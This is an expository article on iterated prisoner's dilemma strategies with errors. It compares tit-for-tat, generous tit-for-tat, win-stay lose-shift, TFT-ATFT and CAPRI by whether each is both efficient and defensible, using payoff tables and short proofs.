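TFT and grim trigger no longer earn R against themselves, so they have stopped being partners. To see whether they are still rivals, we can use a rule from Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*. If Alice responds only to Bob's last move, then in the long run

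her cooperation rate = (her chance of cooperating after he defects) + r × (his cooperation rate),

where r is how much likelier she is to cooperate after he cooperates than after he defects. With slips included, a TFT player cooperates with probability e after a defection and 1 − e after a cooperation, so r = 1 − 2e.

In the donation game with benefit 3 and cost 1, Bob's average lead over Alice per round is 4 × (her cooperation rate − his). If Alice plays TFT with error rate e, his lead is 4e(1 − 2 × his cooperation rate), which is at most 4e. With a 1% error rate, the maximum is 0.04 points per round.

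Even "always defect" can fall behind by an average of 4e points per round. A player using it still cooperates by accident in a share e of rounds, and an opponent who always defects without error gains 4 points on that player each time. Grim trigger can also fall behind by 4e per round once cooperation has ended. In every case the opponent's lead approaches zero as errors become rarer, so both TFT and grim trigger remain rivals in the limit.

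### Can forgiveness fix it?

The obvious remedy for mistakes is to forgive some defections. Akin shows that this works when two partner strategies are both generous, meaning that they sometimes cooperate after the other player defects, whatever their own last move was. From any starting point, the two players eventually return to mutual cooperation and stay there until the next mistake. By contrast, a TFT player and a grim trigger player can end up in either lasting cooperation or lasting defection.

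#### Generous tit-for-tat

Generous TFT forgives each defection with probability q, and without errors it is a partner as long as q is below 2/3. At that limit r is 1/3, and Bob prefers to cooperate only if r is higher. Errors reduce r from 1 − q to (1 − 2e)(1 − q), so the condition becomes

q < 1 − 1/(3(1 − 2e)).

With e = 0.01 the limit is 0.66, compared with 2/3 without mistakes, so rare mistakes hardly change it. For error-free games with other payoffs, Hilbe and colleagues give the limit as the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P). Both expressions equal 2/3 for the payoffs used here.

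Wolfe and Plotkin's rule also gives the payoffs for different values of q. In the table below, every player slips in 1% of moves.

| Chance of forgiving (q) | Two users earn, each | A user earns against "always defect" | "Always defect" earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (TFT) | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 1.83 | −0.09 | 0.34 |
| 1/3 | 1.94 | −0.31 | 1.02 |
| 0.6 | 1.97 | −0.57 | 1.80 |

A little forgiveness restores most of the lost cooperation. Forgiving one defection in ten recovers 0.83 of the 1 point per round that TFT loses. More forgiveness than that adds little when both players use the strategy, but it lets an opponent gain much more by exploiting it. If the strategy forgives each defection with probability q and there are no errors, an opponent who always defects earns 3q per round while the generous player earns −q. The opponent leads by 4q, so even a little forgiveness stops the strategy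 from being a rival.

#### Win-stay lose-shift

Win-stay lose-shift can recover from a mistake without randomness. Suppose that two players use it and Bob defects by accident while Alice cooperates. Bob earns 3, so he defects again, while Alice earns −1, so she switches to defection. Both then earn 0, so they both switch back to cooperation two rounds after the mistake.

Each slip lowers the pair's combined score by 6 points, 2 in the round when it happens and 4 in the round of mutual defection. Slips occur at a rate of 2e, so each player averages about 2 − 6e, or 1.94 when e = 0.01. That is almost exactly what generous TFT earns with q = 1/3.

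According to Hilbe and colleagues, win-stay lose-shift is the only memory-one strategy that keeps cooperating after mutual cooperation, answers a defection with at least one defection, and restores cooperation after at most one round of mutual defection.

Two users of win-stay lose-shift recover from a mistake because each cooperates after mutual defection. But this also lets an opponent who always defects exploit the strategy every second round, so the user averages −0.5 and the defector 1.5. Win-stay lose-shift is therefore not a rival. It is still a partner in this game, but in a donation game with benefit b and cost c, a constant defector averages b/2 against it, so it is a partner only if b/2 < b − c, or b > 2c.

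#### Tit-for-two-tats

Tit-for-two-tats defects only if the other player has defected twice in a row, so two players who use it ignore a single mistake. Each averages about 2 − 2e, or 1.98 when e = 0.01, which is more than they would average with generous TFT or win-stay lose-shift.

However, it is neither a partner nor a rival, because an opponent can exploit it by defecting every other round. It can also lose to an opponent who isn't trying to exploit it. Yi, Baek and Choi (2016), in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, give an example in which it falls into a losing loop against win-stay lose-shift:

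| Round of the loop | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-two-tats** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| **Win-stay lose-shift** | Defects | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |
| **Payoffs** | −1, 3 | −1, 3 | 0, 0 | 3, −1 |

A single accidental defection by the win-stay lose-shift player is enough to start this loop. The defection earns 3 points, so the player repeats it. The tit-for-two-tats player retaliates only after the second defection, when it is already 8 points behind, and wins back only 4 before the loop starts again. Over the four rounds, tit-for-two-tats averages 0.25 points per round and win-stay lose-shift averages 1.25.

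The next table compares the strategies when mistakes are very rare. The third column shows the largest average lead that any opponent can gain per round.

| Strategy | Two users earn, each | Largest lead conceded | Partner? | Rival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 1 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Grim trigger | 0 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Generous TFT, q = 1/3 | 2 | 1.33 | Yes | No |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 2 | 2 | Yes | No |
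| Tit-for-two-tats | 2 | 2 | No | No |

### Why one round of memory isn't enough

There are only 16 deterministic memory-one strategies if we leave out the opening move, so we can check them all. *The Trembling Hand Approach to Automata in Iterated Games* (El Seidy, Arafat and Taha, 2013) draws on earlier work by Nowak, Sigmund and El-Sedy to list how often each outcome occurs between every pair of them when errors are rare. Only three strategies cooperate almost all the time with their own kind: win-stay lose-shift, "always cooperate", and a strategy that cooperates unless both players defected in the previous round. "Always defect" beats all three, earning 1.5 to −0.5 against the first, 3 to −1 against the second, and 2 to −0.67 against the third.

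Yi and colleagues also searched the deterministic strategies with at most one round of memory and found none that combined all three of efficiency, defensibility and the ability to exploit an unconditional cooperator. Murase and Baek say that even the first two cannot be combined with only one round of memory. A short proof shows why, and it extends to strategies that randomise.

#### Strategies that don't randomise

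Suppose Alice's strategy is both efficient and defensible. It has to cooperate after mutual cooperation, or two users could never keep cooperating.

Suppose Alice has just cooperated and Bob has just defected. If her strategy is to cooperate again in this situation, he can defect again. She is then in the same situation, so he can exploit her in every round from then on. So she has to defect.

Next, suppose both have just defected. If her strategy is to cooperate after that, Bob can keep defecting. She cooperates, defects in response to his defection, then cooperates again, and he gains 4 points every two rounds as this repeats. So she has to defect here too.

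The only choice left is what she does after exploiting Bob. If she cooperates, she is playing TFT, and if she defects, she is playing grim trigger. Neither is efficient, because two TFT players both cooperate in only a quarter of rounds and two grim trigger players hardly cooperate at all. So no deterministic memory-one strategy can be both a partner and a rival once players make mistakes.

A memory-one player can't tell what led to a one-sided defection. If Alice cooperated and Bob defected, he may have just broken off cooperation, or he may be punishing her for a mistake in the round before. She should retaliate in the first case and accept the punishment in the second, but the last round looks the same in both. As Yi and colleagues observe, players need at least two rounds of memory to tell whether their own last move was a mistake. Contrite TFT avoids this problem by tracking each player's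 standing, which the last round's moves don't show.

#### Strategies that randomise

Alice might try forgiving at random, often enough to restore cooperation but too rarely for Bob to profit. We can check whether this works by going through her four probabilities, pCC, pCD, pDC and pDD.

Efficiency requires pCC = 1. If pCC were lower, two users would keep abandoning cooperation even without slips, however rare errors became.

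Akin's identity gave conditions on the other three probabilities that are enough to make a strategy a rival. Two strategies Bob could play show that these conditions are also necessary. First, he could always defect. If pDD is above 0, Alice keeps returning to cooperation and Bob ends up ahead, so a rival needs pDD = 0. It also needs pCD below 1, because otherwise a single accidental cooperation would lead Alice to keep cooperating with him until her next slip.

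Second, Bob could always play the opposite of Alice's last move. Starting from mutual cooperation, the game then goes through a cycle:

1. Bob defects, and keeps exploiting Alice until she defects. This takes 1/(1 − pCD) rounds on average.
2. When she defects, both have defected. Bob now cooperates, while Alice defects because pDD = 0.
3. She keeps exploiting him until she cooperates, which takes 1/pDC rounds on average.
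4. Both have now cooperated, and the cycle starts again.

Bob gets ahead if the first of these averages is larger than the second, which happens when pCD + pDC is above 1. A rival strategy therefore needs

pDD = 0 and pCD + pDC ≤ 1.

For example, a player who always cooperates after exploiting Bob (pDC = 1) can never forgive him for exploiting her (pCD = 0). The more readily she stops exploiting Bob, the less often she can forgive him.

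Now suppose that two players share a strategy that meets these conditions, and one of them slips. One player has just cooperated and the other has just defected. In the next round, they both cooperate with probability

pCD × pDC,

and they both defect with probability

(1 − pCD)(1 − pDC) = 1 − pCD − pDC + pCD × pDC.

Since pCD + pDC is at most 1, the players are at least as likely to both defect in the next round as to both cooperate. If neither happens, one player has again cooperated while the other defected, and the same odds apply in the following round. A broken partnership is therefore at least as likely to end in mutual defection as in mutual cooperation.

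Once both players have defected, pDD = 0 keeps them defecting until one of them slips. Such slips are about as frequent as those that break up mutual cooperation, so over the long run the players spend at least as much time in mutual defection as in mutual cooperation. They can therefore cooperate with each other in at most half of all rounds, but efficiency requires cooperation in nearly all of them.

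TFT is a special case because both probabilities are 0, so only slips can end the alternation. As calculated earlier, two TFT players both cooperate in a quarter of rounds. If pCD and pDC are both ½, the two probabilities are each ¼, and when errors are rare the players split their time almost equally between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Their payoffs average 1 each, the same as for two TFT players. No other choice of probabilities solves the problem, so no memory-one strategy can be both a partner and a rival under error.

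#### How close can a memory-one strategy come?

The proof rules out a strategy that meets both conditions exactly, but generous TFT can come very close if errors are rare enough. Suppose that players slip once in 10,000 moves and forgive one defection in 100. Two users then average 1.98 points per round, and a constant defector can get only about 0.04 points per round ahead, which would be good enough for many purposes.

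This only works because accidental defections are much rarer than forgiveness. If players make mistakes in 1% of moves and still forgive only 1% of defections, two users average 1.33. To raise this to 1.83, they have to forgive 10% of defections, as in the earlier table, but a constant defector then leads by about 0.43 per round. A player who doesn't know the error rate can't be sure of choosing a suitable forgiveness rate q. For any fixed q above 0, the defector's lead is at least 4q even without errors.

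### Partners when players move in turn

So far we've called a strategy a partner if it meets the definition as the error rate approaches zero. At a fixed error rate, the requirement that no opponent can do better by switching is stricter. For example, two generous TFT players with q = 1/3 and a 1% error rate average 1.942 each. If one of them switches to "always cooperate", that player's average rises to 1.960. Retaliating against an accidental defection lowers a player's own average payoff, so each player would do better without it. The gain from switching shrinks toward zero as errors become rarer, but it stays positive at any positive error rate.

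No one has found all the memory-one partners in the ordinary game with errors, although generous TFT at the right level of generosity and win-stay lose-shift are known examples. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* (Park, Nowak and Hilbe, 2022) gives the complete set for the version in which players take turns and each sees the other's latest move before choosing, as in many exchanges of favours.

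They first proved that a player facing a memory-one opponent in this game never needs to remember more than the opponent's last move. So to find out whether a strategy is a Nash equilibrium, it is enough to test it against four replies: always defecting, always cooperating, copying the opponent's last move, and doing the opposite of that move.

Without errors, the conditions for a partner are the same as in the ordinary game. For benefit 3 and cost 1, they are

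pCC = 1, pCD ≤ 1 − pDD/2 and pCD ≤ 1 − pDC/3.

These allow a wide range of values for the other three probabilities. TFT, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift all qualify, as long as the first two start by cooperating.

Taking turns changes what happens after a mistake. If Alice and Bob both play TFT and Bob defects by accident, Alice copies him, he copies her, and both defect until the next mistake. If both play win-stay lose-shift, they no longer recover from mistakes either. Alice defects after Bob's mistake, and because they now choose at different times, they fall into a lasting pattern in which each cooperates on only one turn in three.

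With any positive error rate, the range of possible partners shrinks from a three-dimensional region to a line segment. Park and colleagues show that a partner must cooperate whenever the other player has just cooperated, so pCC = pDC = 1. After mutual defection, it must cooperate with one exact probability, which depends on the payoffs, the error rate and pCD. This probability ensures that neither "always cooperate" nor TFT does better against the strategy than the strategy does against itself. All these strategies would cooperate with one another and earn the same if there were no errors, but when errors occur, they differ in how fast they restore cooperation and how much they gain from the other player's mistakes.

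The segment runs from generous TFT to a strategy that Park and colleagues call stochastic firm-but-fair, which never cooperates right after the other player has exploited it. The values below are for a 1% error rate.

| Strategy | After mutual cooperation | After being exploited | After exploiting the other | After mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous TFT | 1 | 0.660 | 1 | 0.660 |
| Stochastic firm-but-fair | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.658 |

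Every strategy on the segment randomises, so no deterministic memory-one strategy is a partner in this game. Partners exist only if the error rate e is below ½(1 − c/b), which is 1/3 here. With more frequent errors, a player's response depends too little on what the other player meant to do.

None of these strategies is close to being a rival, because all of them cooperate about two-thirds of the time after mutual defection. As errors become rare, a constant defector earns 2 per round against generous TFT, whose user earns −0.67. Stochastic firm-but-fair concedes less to a constant defector than any other strategy on the segment, but its user still earns −0.4 while the defector earns 1.2.

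## How does remembering two rounds make both roles possible?

No strategy that remembers only the last round can be both a partner and a rival when players make mistakes, but eight deterministic strategies that remember the last two rounds can. The best known is TFT-ATFT, which Yi and colleagues found by deciding what a good strategy should achieve and then testing every candidate.

### A search by criteria

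A deterministic memory-two strategy specifies a move for every possible record of the last two rounds. Each round has four possible outcomes, so there are 16 records. With two possible moves for each record, there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 strategies. This total leaves out differences in opening moves because mistakes eventually erase their effect on the long-run average.

Yi and colleagues required a strategy to have three properties. The first two, efficiency and defensibility, together make it a friendly rival. The third, distinguishability, means that the strategy earns more than an opponent who always cooperates, by a margin that doesn't shrink to zero as errors become rare.

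This kind of search avoids a full tournament of more than two billion pairings. Testing a strategy for efficiency takes one match against a copy of itself, and testing it for distinguishability takes one match against "always cooperate". Only the strategies that passed both tests had to be tested for defensibility against all 65,536 possible opponents, from every starting point. Opponents with longer memories need no separate test, because Alice can lose repeatedly only if the game repeats a loop among her 16 records, and some memory-two opponent can produce any such loop.

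Murase and Baek give the number of strategies that have each property:

| Deterministic memory-two strategies | Number |
|---|---|
| All | 65,536 |
| Efficient | 7,639 |
| Defensible | 2,144 |
| Efficient and defensible | 8 |
| Efficient, defensible and distinguishing | 4 |

If efficiency and defensibility were unrelated, about 250 strategies would have both. Only 8 do, so a strategy that has one is much less likely to have the other.

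### Why exploit a player who always cooperates?

A strategy can be both a partner and a rival without distinguishability. Yi and colleagues added this requirement with populations in mind, where successful strategies spread. Suppose everyone plays TFT and nobody makes mistakes. A newcomer who always cooperates earns exactly as much as the others, so such players can become common by chance, a process called neutral drift. Players who always defect can then exploit them.

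Mistakes make this worse. With a 1% error rate, two TFT players average 1.00 each, but a lone unconditional cooperator among them averages 1.95 because that player never retaliates. Baek, Jeong, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) found in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* that unconditional cooperators easily invade a TFT population and that defectors then quickly undermine the cooperators.

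A distinguishing strategy closes this route, since an unconditional cooperator earns less against it than its users earn from one another. But Murase and Baek (2018) acknowledge in *Seven rules to avoid the tragedy of the commons* that a population could still drift to unconditional cooperation through some third strategy. García and van Veelen (2018) show in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that when the game is long but later rounds count for less, every Nash equilibrium can be undermined in a similar way, when a harmless newcomer makes it possible for a harmful one to spread. Distinguishability therefore removes one well-known weakness of TFT but does not make a strategy permanently stable.

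### The rule and its 16 moves

Anti-tit-for-tat (ATFT) does the opposite of the co-player's last move. A TFT-ATFT player combines it with TFT as follows:

1. Normally, play TFT.
2. After making a mistake, switch to ATFT.
3. Return to TFT when both players have cooperated, or when the co-player has defected alone twice in a row.

Under TFT, Alice's last move should match Bob's move in the round before it. If it doesn't, she treats it as a mistake.

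The table gives her next move for each record, with the older move first in each pair. Bold marks the moves that follow ATFT.

| Alice's last two moves | Bob's: CC | Bob's: CD | Bob's: DC | Bob's: DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CC** | C | D | C | D |
| **CD** | **D** | **C** | C | D |
| **DC** | C | D | C | **C** |
| **DD** | **D** | **C** | C | D |

In eight of the 16 records, Alice's last move matches Bob's move in the round before, and she plays TFT. In five of the other eight, she plays ATFT. The remaining three are the exits in the third rule. In two of these, both players have just cooperated, so she cooperates again. In the third, she has cooperated twice while Bob defected twice, so she defects.

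Alice's own move from two rounds ago affects her choice in only one case. If Bob defected in both of the last two rounds and Alice cooperated in the last one, she now plays the opposite of her move two rounds ago. She still needs to remember that move, though. Murase and Baek (2023), in *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity*, counted a player's own remembered moves separately from the co-player's, and found no friendly rival that remembers fewer than four moves in total.

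*Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) points out that many memory-two strategies are hard to interpret, because a list of 16 entries need not follow any pattern. TFT-ATFT is an exception. In *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas*, Murase and Baek merge records that lead to the same future behaviour and reduce the strategy to four internal states. Two of these are the ordinary TFT states, "cooperate" and "defect". The other two handle Alice's mistaken defections. After such a mistake, she keeps defecting until Bob defects as well, then cooperates once whatever he does, and resumes TFT with another cooperation.

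All eight friendly rivals agree on 13 of the 16 moves. Like TFT-ATFT, three of the others distinguish unconditional cooperators, and they differ from it only in how they respond when both players defect by mistake at the same time. The four that fail the distinguishability test match TFT-ATFT and these three, except that they go back to cooperating if Alice has defected twice and Bob has cooperated throughout.

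### How two users recover

Suppose Alice and Bob both use TFT-ATFT and have been cooperating, and then Alice defects by accident.

| | Slip | Next round | Next | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice** | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| **Bob** | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |
| **Payoffs (hers, his)** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 |

After the slip, Alice finds that her defection didn't match Bob's earlier cooperation. She switches to ATFT and does the opposite of his last move, so she defects again. Bob has made no mistake, so he stays with TFT and defects in response to her slip.

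In the third round, Alice does the opposite of Bob's last move and cooperates, while he copies her last move and defects. This punishes her and cancels the 4-point lead that her slip gave her. In the fourth round, she again does the opposite of his defection, and he copies her cooperation. Both have now cooperated, so Alice returns to TFT. Each player has defected twice and earned 2 points in the three rounds before cooperation resumed, compared with the 6 points each would have earned without the mistake.

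Alice needs her second defection, even though it seems to aggravate the conflict. If she cooperated right after her mistake, Bob would defect in that same round, and the two remembered rounds would be a lone defection by Alice followed by one by Bob. Bob can produce that record at any time by alternating his moves against TFT, so Alice must retaliate there to remain defensible, and the two would be stuck in the usual TFT cycle of retaliation. By defecting a second time, she reaches a record that can arise only after her own mistake. If she remembered a third round, she could tell her mistake from Bob's alternation and skip the second defection, as a strategy called CAPRI does.

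If both players slip in the same round, recovery is quicker:

| | Both slip | Next round | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice** | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| **Bob** | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |

If both players defect by mistake in the same round, each notices their own unprovoked defection and does the opposite of the other's last move, so both cooperate. The efficiency test alone doesn't determine this response, because simultaneous slips have a probability of only e² and their effect on the long-run average is negligible. That is why four strategies passed all three tests. Yi and colleagues chose among them by requiring that players also return to cooperation after a double slip. If the players defected after a double slip, they would remain in mutual defection, and if they cooperated once and then defected, they would alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual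 defection.

TFT-ATFT also lets players escape mutual defection after a single mistake. If Alice cooperates by accident while both are defecting, she treats this as a mistake and does the opposite of Bob's defection, so she cooperates again. Bob, playing TFT, copies her first cooperation, so both now cooperate.

### Why Bob can't profit from the same rules

Bob might hope to take advantage of Alice's willingness to make amends. After her slip, he can follow the recovery through the third round, when he exploits her and evens the score. If he then defects again when he should cooperate, he moves 4 points ahead, because she cooperates in that round too.

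After Alice has cooperated twice while her opponent defected twice, she returns to TFT and defects. If she continued with ATFT, she would cooperate for as long as he defected. Under TFT, he can restore cooperation only by cooperating while she defects, which erases his lead. The extra defection earns him 3 points instead of 2, and the next round earns him −1 instead of 2, so he ends up 2 points worse off than if he had completed the recovery. If he never cooperates again, his lead stays at 4 points and he gives up all later gains from cooperation.

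Bob can't gain from this repeatedly because he can't bring about the recovery himself. As long as Alice makes no mistakes, every record she sees is one of the eight in which she plays TFT, whatever Bob does. Of the other eight records, seven are what Yi and colleagues call transient: the game can pass through them after Alice slips but can't return to them unless she slips again. Bob can make the eighth recur, but only by cooperating while she defects, so he falls 4 points further behind her in every round.

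If Alice is a memory-one player, who remembers only the last round, Bob can exploit her. He can defect until she defects too, then cooperate once. Alice sees only that she defected and he cooperated, which is also what she would see if she had defected by mistake. Any rule she has for making amends then lets him return to cooperation while keeping the lead he gained by defecting. If she remembers two rounds, she can see that he defected before she did.

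Murase and Baek's 2018 paper generalizes this argument to prove that a defensible strategy that recovers from k mistakes must remember more than k rounds. Otherwise, an opponent can deliberately create a history that looks like the player's own run of errors.

Because Bob can't trigger the recovery, Alice can announce her strategy in advance. She also doesn't need to know the payoffs, since none of the 16 moves depends on them. Win-stay lose-shift and generous tit-for-tat are partners only for suitable payoffs.

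### How well it does at a realistic error rate

The guarantees hold in the limit of rare errors. They also require a long game, and Yi and colleagues assume many more rounds than the average interval between mistakes. At a fixed error rate, TFT-ATFT falls somewhat short of both ideals. The figures below assume that every player makes a mistake in 1% of moves.

| Strategy | Two users earn, each | Average lead of "always defect" |
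|---|---|---|
| TFT | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Generous TFT, q = 0.1 | 1.83 | 0.43 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1.94 | 1.96 |
| TFT-ATFT | 1.89 | 0.08 |

TFT-ATFT earns more with its own kind than this version of generous TFT does, and it concedes less to a defector. Compared with win-stay lose-shift, it earns slightly less with its own kind, because it takes one round longer to recover from a mistake, but it concedes far less to a defector. A defector still gains twice as much against TFT-ATFT as against TFT. When Alice cooperates by accident, she cooperates once more to try to restore cooperation, so Bob can exploit her twice.

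For small e, two users average about 2 − 12e. Ordinary recoveries account for 8e of the loss, and second mistakes during a recovery account for the other 4e.

### Does Alice need to know Bob's intention?

Under TFT-ATFT, Alice doesn't need to know whether Bob meant to defect. She copies his defection either way and leaves the next step to him. If he slipped and uses the same strategy, he defects once more and then cooperates while she punishes him, after which they are even. If he defected on purpose, he can go through the same steps, but he gains no advantage over her and loses 4 points compared with steady cooperation. If he refuses to accept punishment, she keeps defecting, because her forgiveness depends on what he has repaid.

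The player who made a mistake has to repair it, so both players need to use TFT-ATFT. If Alice uses it and Bob uses plain TFT, she repairs her own mistakes, but Bob's start a feud that can end only by accident. When errors are rare, each player's average payoff is 1.5, halfway between what two TFT players get and what two TFT-ATFT players get.

Alice's strategy relies on the record of moves to identify her mistakes, not on what she may know about her intentions. She compares her last move with Bob's move in the round before, which shows only whether she departed from TFT. When she departs from TFT on purpose during a recovery, the comparison still registers a mistake. This false detection is useful because it keeps her on ATFT until the recovery is complete.

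The opposite error is harmful. Suppose Alice has defected by accident and should now defect again, but cooperates by mistake. Her cooperation matches Bob's earlier cooperation, so the record looks like ordinary TFT and she doesn't notice either mistake. The two players then take turns defecting until another mistake breaks the pattern. A mistake in either of the next two rounds can go unnoticed in the same way, and one of these leads to lasting mutual defection. A player who remembers two rounds can therefore identify an isolated mistake of her own, but not always a second one that follows closely.

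Alice doesn't always apologize for a mistake. If Bob always cooperates, he doesn't retaliate when she defects by accident, and ATFT tells her to keep defecting until one of them makes another mistake. In the limit of rare errors, she exploits him in a third of all rounds, so she averages 2.33 and he averages 1. She does this whatever his reason for not retaliating. Distinguishability requires this exploitation of a player who always cooperates.

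## What does a third remembered round add?

A third remembered round lets two players repair a mistake in two rounds instead of the three that TFT-ATFT needs. It also raises the number of deterministic friendly rivals from eight to about seven trillion, which don't have to be variants of tit-for-tat (TFT). The best known, CAPRI, responds to most opponents much like grim trigger, but two CAPRI players can recover from mistakes.

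### Seven trillion friendly rivals

Three rounds of play can produce 64 different records. A deterministic memory-three strategy prescribes one of two moves for each, so there are 2⁶⁴ such strategies, or about 18 quintillion. Murase and Baek searched the whole set with a supercomputer in 2020.

| Deterministic strategies | Two rounds of memory | Three rounds of memory |
|---|---|---|
| All | 65,536 | about 1.84 × 10¹⁹ |
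| Friendly rivals | 8 | 7,018,265,885,034 |
| Friendly rivals that also exploit unconditional cooperators | 4 | 4,261,844,305,281 |
| Share that are friendly rivals | 1 in 8,192 | 1 in 2.6 million |

Friendly rivals are therefore far more numerous with three rounds of memory, but much harder to find by chance.

The 4.26 trillion strategies in the third row share only four of their 64 moves. One is to cooperate after three rounds of mutual cooperation. The other three are defections that protect Alice against a Bob who always defects. After three rounds of his defection, she must defect if she cooperated in all three rounds, only in the earliest one, or in none of them. Cooperating next in any of these cases would prevent her from ever settling into steady defection, and Bob would keep gaining on her.

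Yi and colleagues had expected little from a third round. They thought it might shorten the recovery from a mistake or help with two mistakes in a row, but that the effect on overall performance would be minor, because TFT-ATFT relies mainly on the co-player's last move. Murase and Baek's search turned up 839 different ways of recovering from a single accidental defection. These are the four most common:

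| Player who slipped | Other player | Share of the 4.26 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| D C C | C D C | 21.3% |
| D C D C | C D D C | 12.2% |
| D D C C | C D D C | 10.3% |
| D C C D C | C D C D C | 9.6% |

TFT-ATFT's recovery is the third in the table. The most common recovery is also the shortest possible, because the other player has to defect at least once in response, or a deliberate defection would go unpunished.

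### How to test a strategy without a tournament

A tournament among 2⁶⁴ strategies would need more than 10³⁸ pairings. Murase and Baek instead applied the same criteria as in the memory-two search. Testing the strategies one by one would still take more than 580 years at a billion per second, but a single bad move can rule out a huge number of them at once. For example, half of all memory-three strategies cooperate after three rounds of mutual defection, and none of these can be a rival.

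A graph with one point for each of the 64 records can show whether Alice's strategy is defensible. Her strategy fixes her next move at every point, but Bob can choose either move, so two arrows lead from each point to the records that could come next. Each arrow is labelled +1 if Alice exploits Bob in that round, −1 if he exploits her, and 0 if they make the same move. If the labels around some closed loop add up to less than zero, Bob can repeat that loop forever and gain each time. If there is no such loop, the strategy is defensible. Standard shortest-path algorithms can find these loops without listing every route.

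The efficiency test uses the same 64 points, but Bob uses the same strategy as Alice. Only one arrow leaves each point, so without mistakes the players always end up in a loop. Mistakes can move them from one loop to another. When mistakes are rare, the players spend nearly all their time in the loops that take the most mistakes to leave and the fewest to reach.

Two TFT players have three loops: mutual cooperation, mutual defection and alternation. One slip is enough to move them out of any loop, so TFT fails the test. Two CAPRI players have only two loops, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Leaving cooperation takes two slips close together, but leaving defection takes only one. With an error rate of one in a thousand, they therefore spend about 150 times as long in mutual cooperation as in mutual defection, and the ratio grows without limit as errors become rarer.

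The test for exploiting unconditional cooperators works in the same way, with "always cooperate" as the opponent.

### CAPRI's five rules

Murase and Baek picked CAPRI out of the trillions of candidates because its 64 moves follow from five rules that are easy to state. Its name comes from the rules' first letters: cooperate, accept, punish, recover, and "in all the other cases, defect". In the table below, CCD/CCC means that Alice cooperated twice and then defected, while Bob cooperated in all three rounds.

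| Rule | Records (Alice's moves/Bob's moves) | Alice's next move |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate after steady mutual cooperation | CCC/CCC | C |
| Accept punishment after defecting by mistake | CCD/CCC, CDC/CCD, DCC/CDC, CCC/DCC | C |
| Punish Bob once if he breaks off cooperation | CCC/CCD | D |
| …then return to cooperation if he accepts it | CCD/CDC, CDC/DCC, DCC/CCC | C |
| Recover if Bob cooperates during mutual defection | DDD/DDC, DDC/DCC, DCC/CCC | C |
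| …or if Alice does | DDC/DDD, DCC/DDC, CCC/DCC | C |
| …or if both do | DDC/DDC, DCC/DCC | C |
| Otherwise defect | The other 49 records | D |

Two records appear twice, because different events can lead to them. Alice cooperates after only 14 of the 64 records. Most of these 14 belong to a particular sequence of repairs, and if Bob departs from it, she usually defects.

### Recovery in two rounds

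Suppose Alice and Bob both use CAPRI, and Alice defects by accident.

| | Slip | Next round | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice** | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| **Bob** | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| **Payoffs (hers, his)** | 3, −1 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 |

After her slip, Alice sees CCD/CCC and accepts punishment by cooperating. Bob sees CCC/CCD and punishes her by defecting. Each has now defected once, so the record is CDC/CCD for her and CCD/CDC for him, and the rule for each record is to cooperate. The remaining entries under "accept" and "punish" keep them cooperating until the slip has passed out of memory.

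Each player loses 2 points from the mistake compared with steady cooperation. Under TFT-ATFT, each loses 4, because the player who made the mistake has to defect a second time before cooperating again.

The repair requires Bob's punishment. If he cooperates in the second round instead, Alice's record becomes CDC/CCC, which none of the first four rules covers, so she defects. If Bob always cooperates, she keeps defecting, and only two slips close together can bring her back to cooperation. As errors become rare, she averages 3 against him and he averages −1. He would average 1 against TFT-ATFT.

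### Why two rounds of memory are not enough

To recover this quickly with only two remembered rounds, Alice would need to cooperate after two records: CD/DC, when Bob has slipped and accepted his punishment, and DC/CD, when she has slipped and accepted hers. Bob could take advantage of this by repeating four moves:

| Round of the loop | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice** | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
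| **Bob** | Defects | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| **Payoffs (hers, his)** | −1, 3 | 3, −1 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 |

Alice's opponent defects in round 1. She punishes him in round 2 while he cooperates, which evens the score. She then cooperates in round 3, but he defects again. The last two rounds are now DC/CD, which is exactly what she would see if she had defected by mistake in round 2 and he had punished her in round 3, so she cooperates once more. After another round of mutual cooperation, he can start again.

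Bob gains 4 points on Alice in each loop, averaging 1.75 per round to her 0.75. He would average 2 by always cooperating, so the loop gives him no reason to stop cooperating. But because he outscores her, Alice's strategy is not a rival.

A third remembered round solves the problem by letting Alice distinguish Bob's trick from a genuine slip. After round 3, she sees CDC/DCD, whereas after a slip she would see CDC/CCD. Bob's earliest move shows whether her defection was a response to his. CAPRI cooperates after the slip and defects after the trick.

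Bob has no other way around the rules. If play starts from mutual cooperation and Alice makes no mistakes, she cooperates only when Bob's score is level with hers or lower. If he exploits her, he goes 4 points ahead and she defects. To get her to cooperate again, he first has to cooperate while she defects, which erases his lead. His lead therefore never exceeds 4 points, however long they play.

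### CAPRI, TFT-ATFT and grim trigger

Two grim trigger players can't escape from mutual defection, but two CAPRI players can. If either one cooperates by mistake, both cooperate from the next round on. Two TFT-ATFT players recover just as quickly. CAPRI and TFT-ATFT also concede the same small lead to an opponent who always defects.

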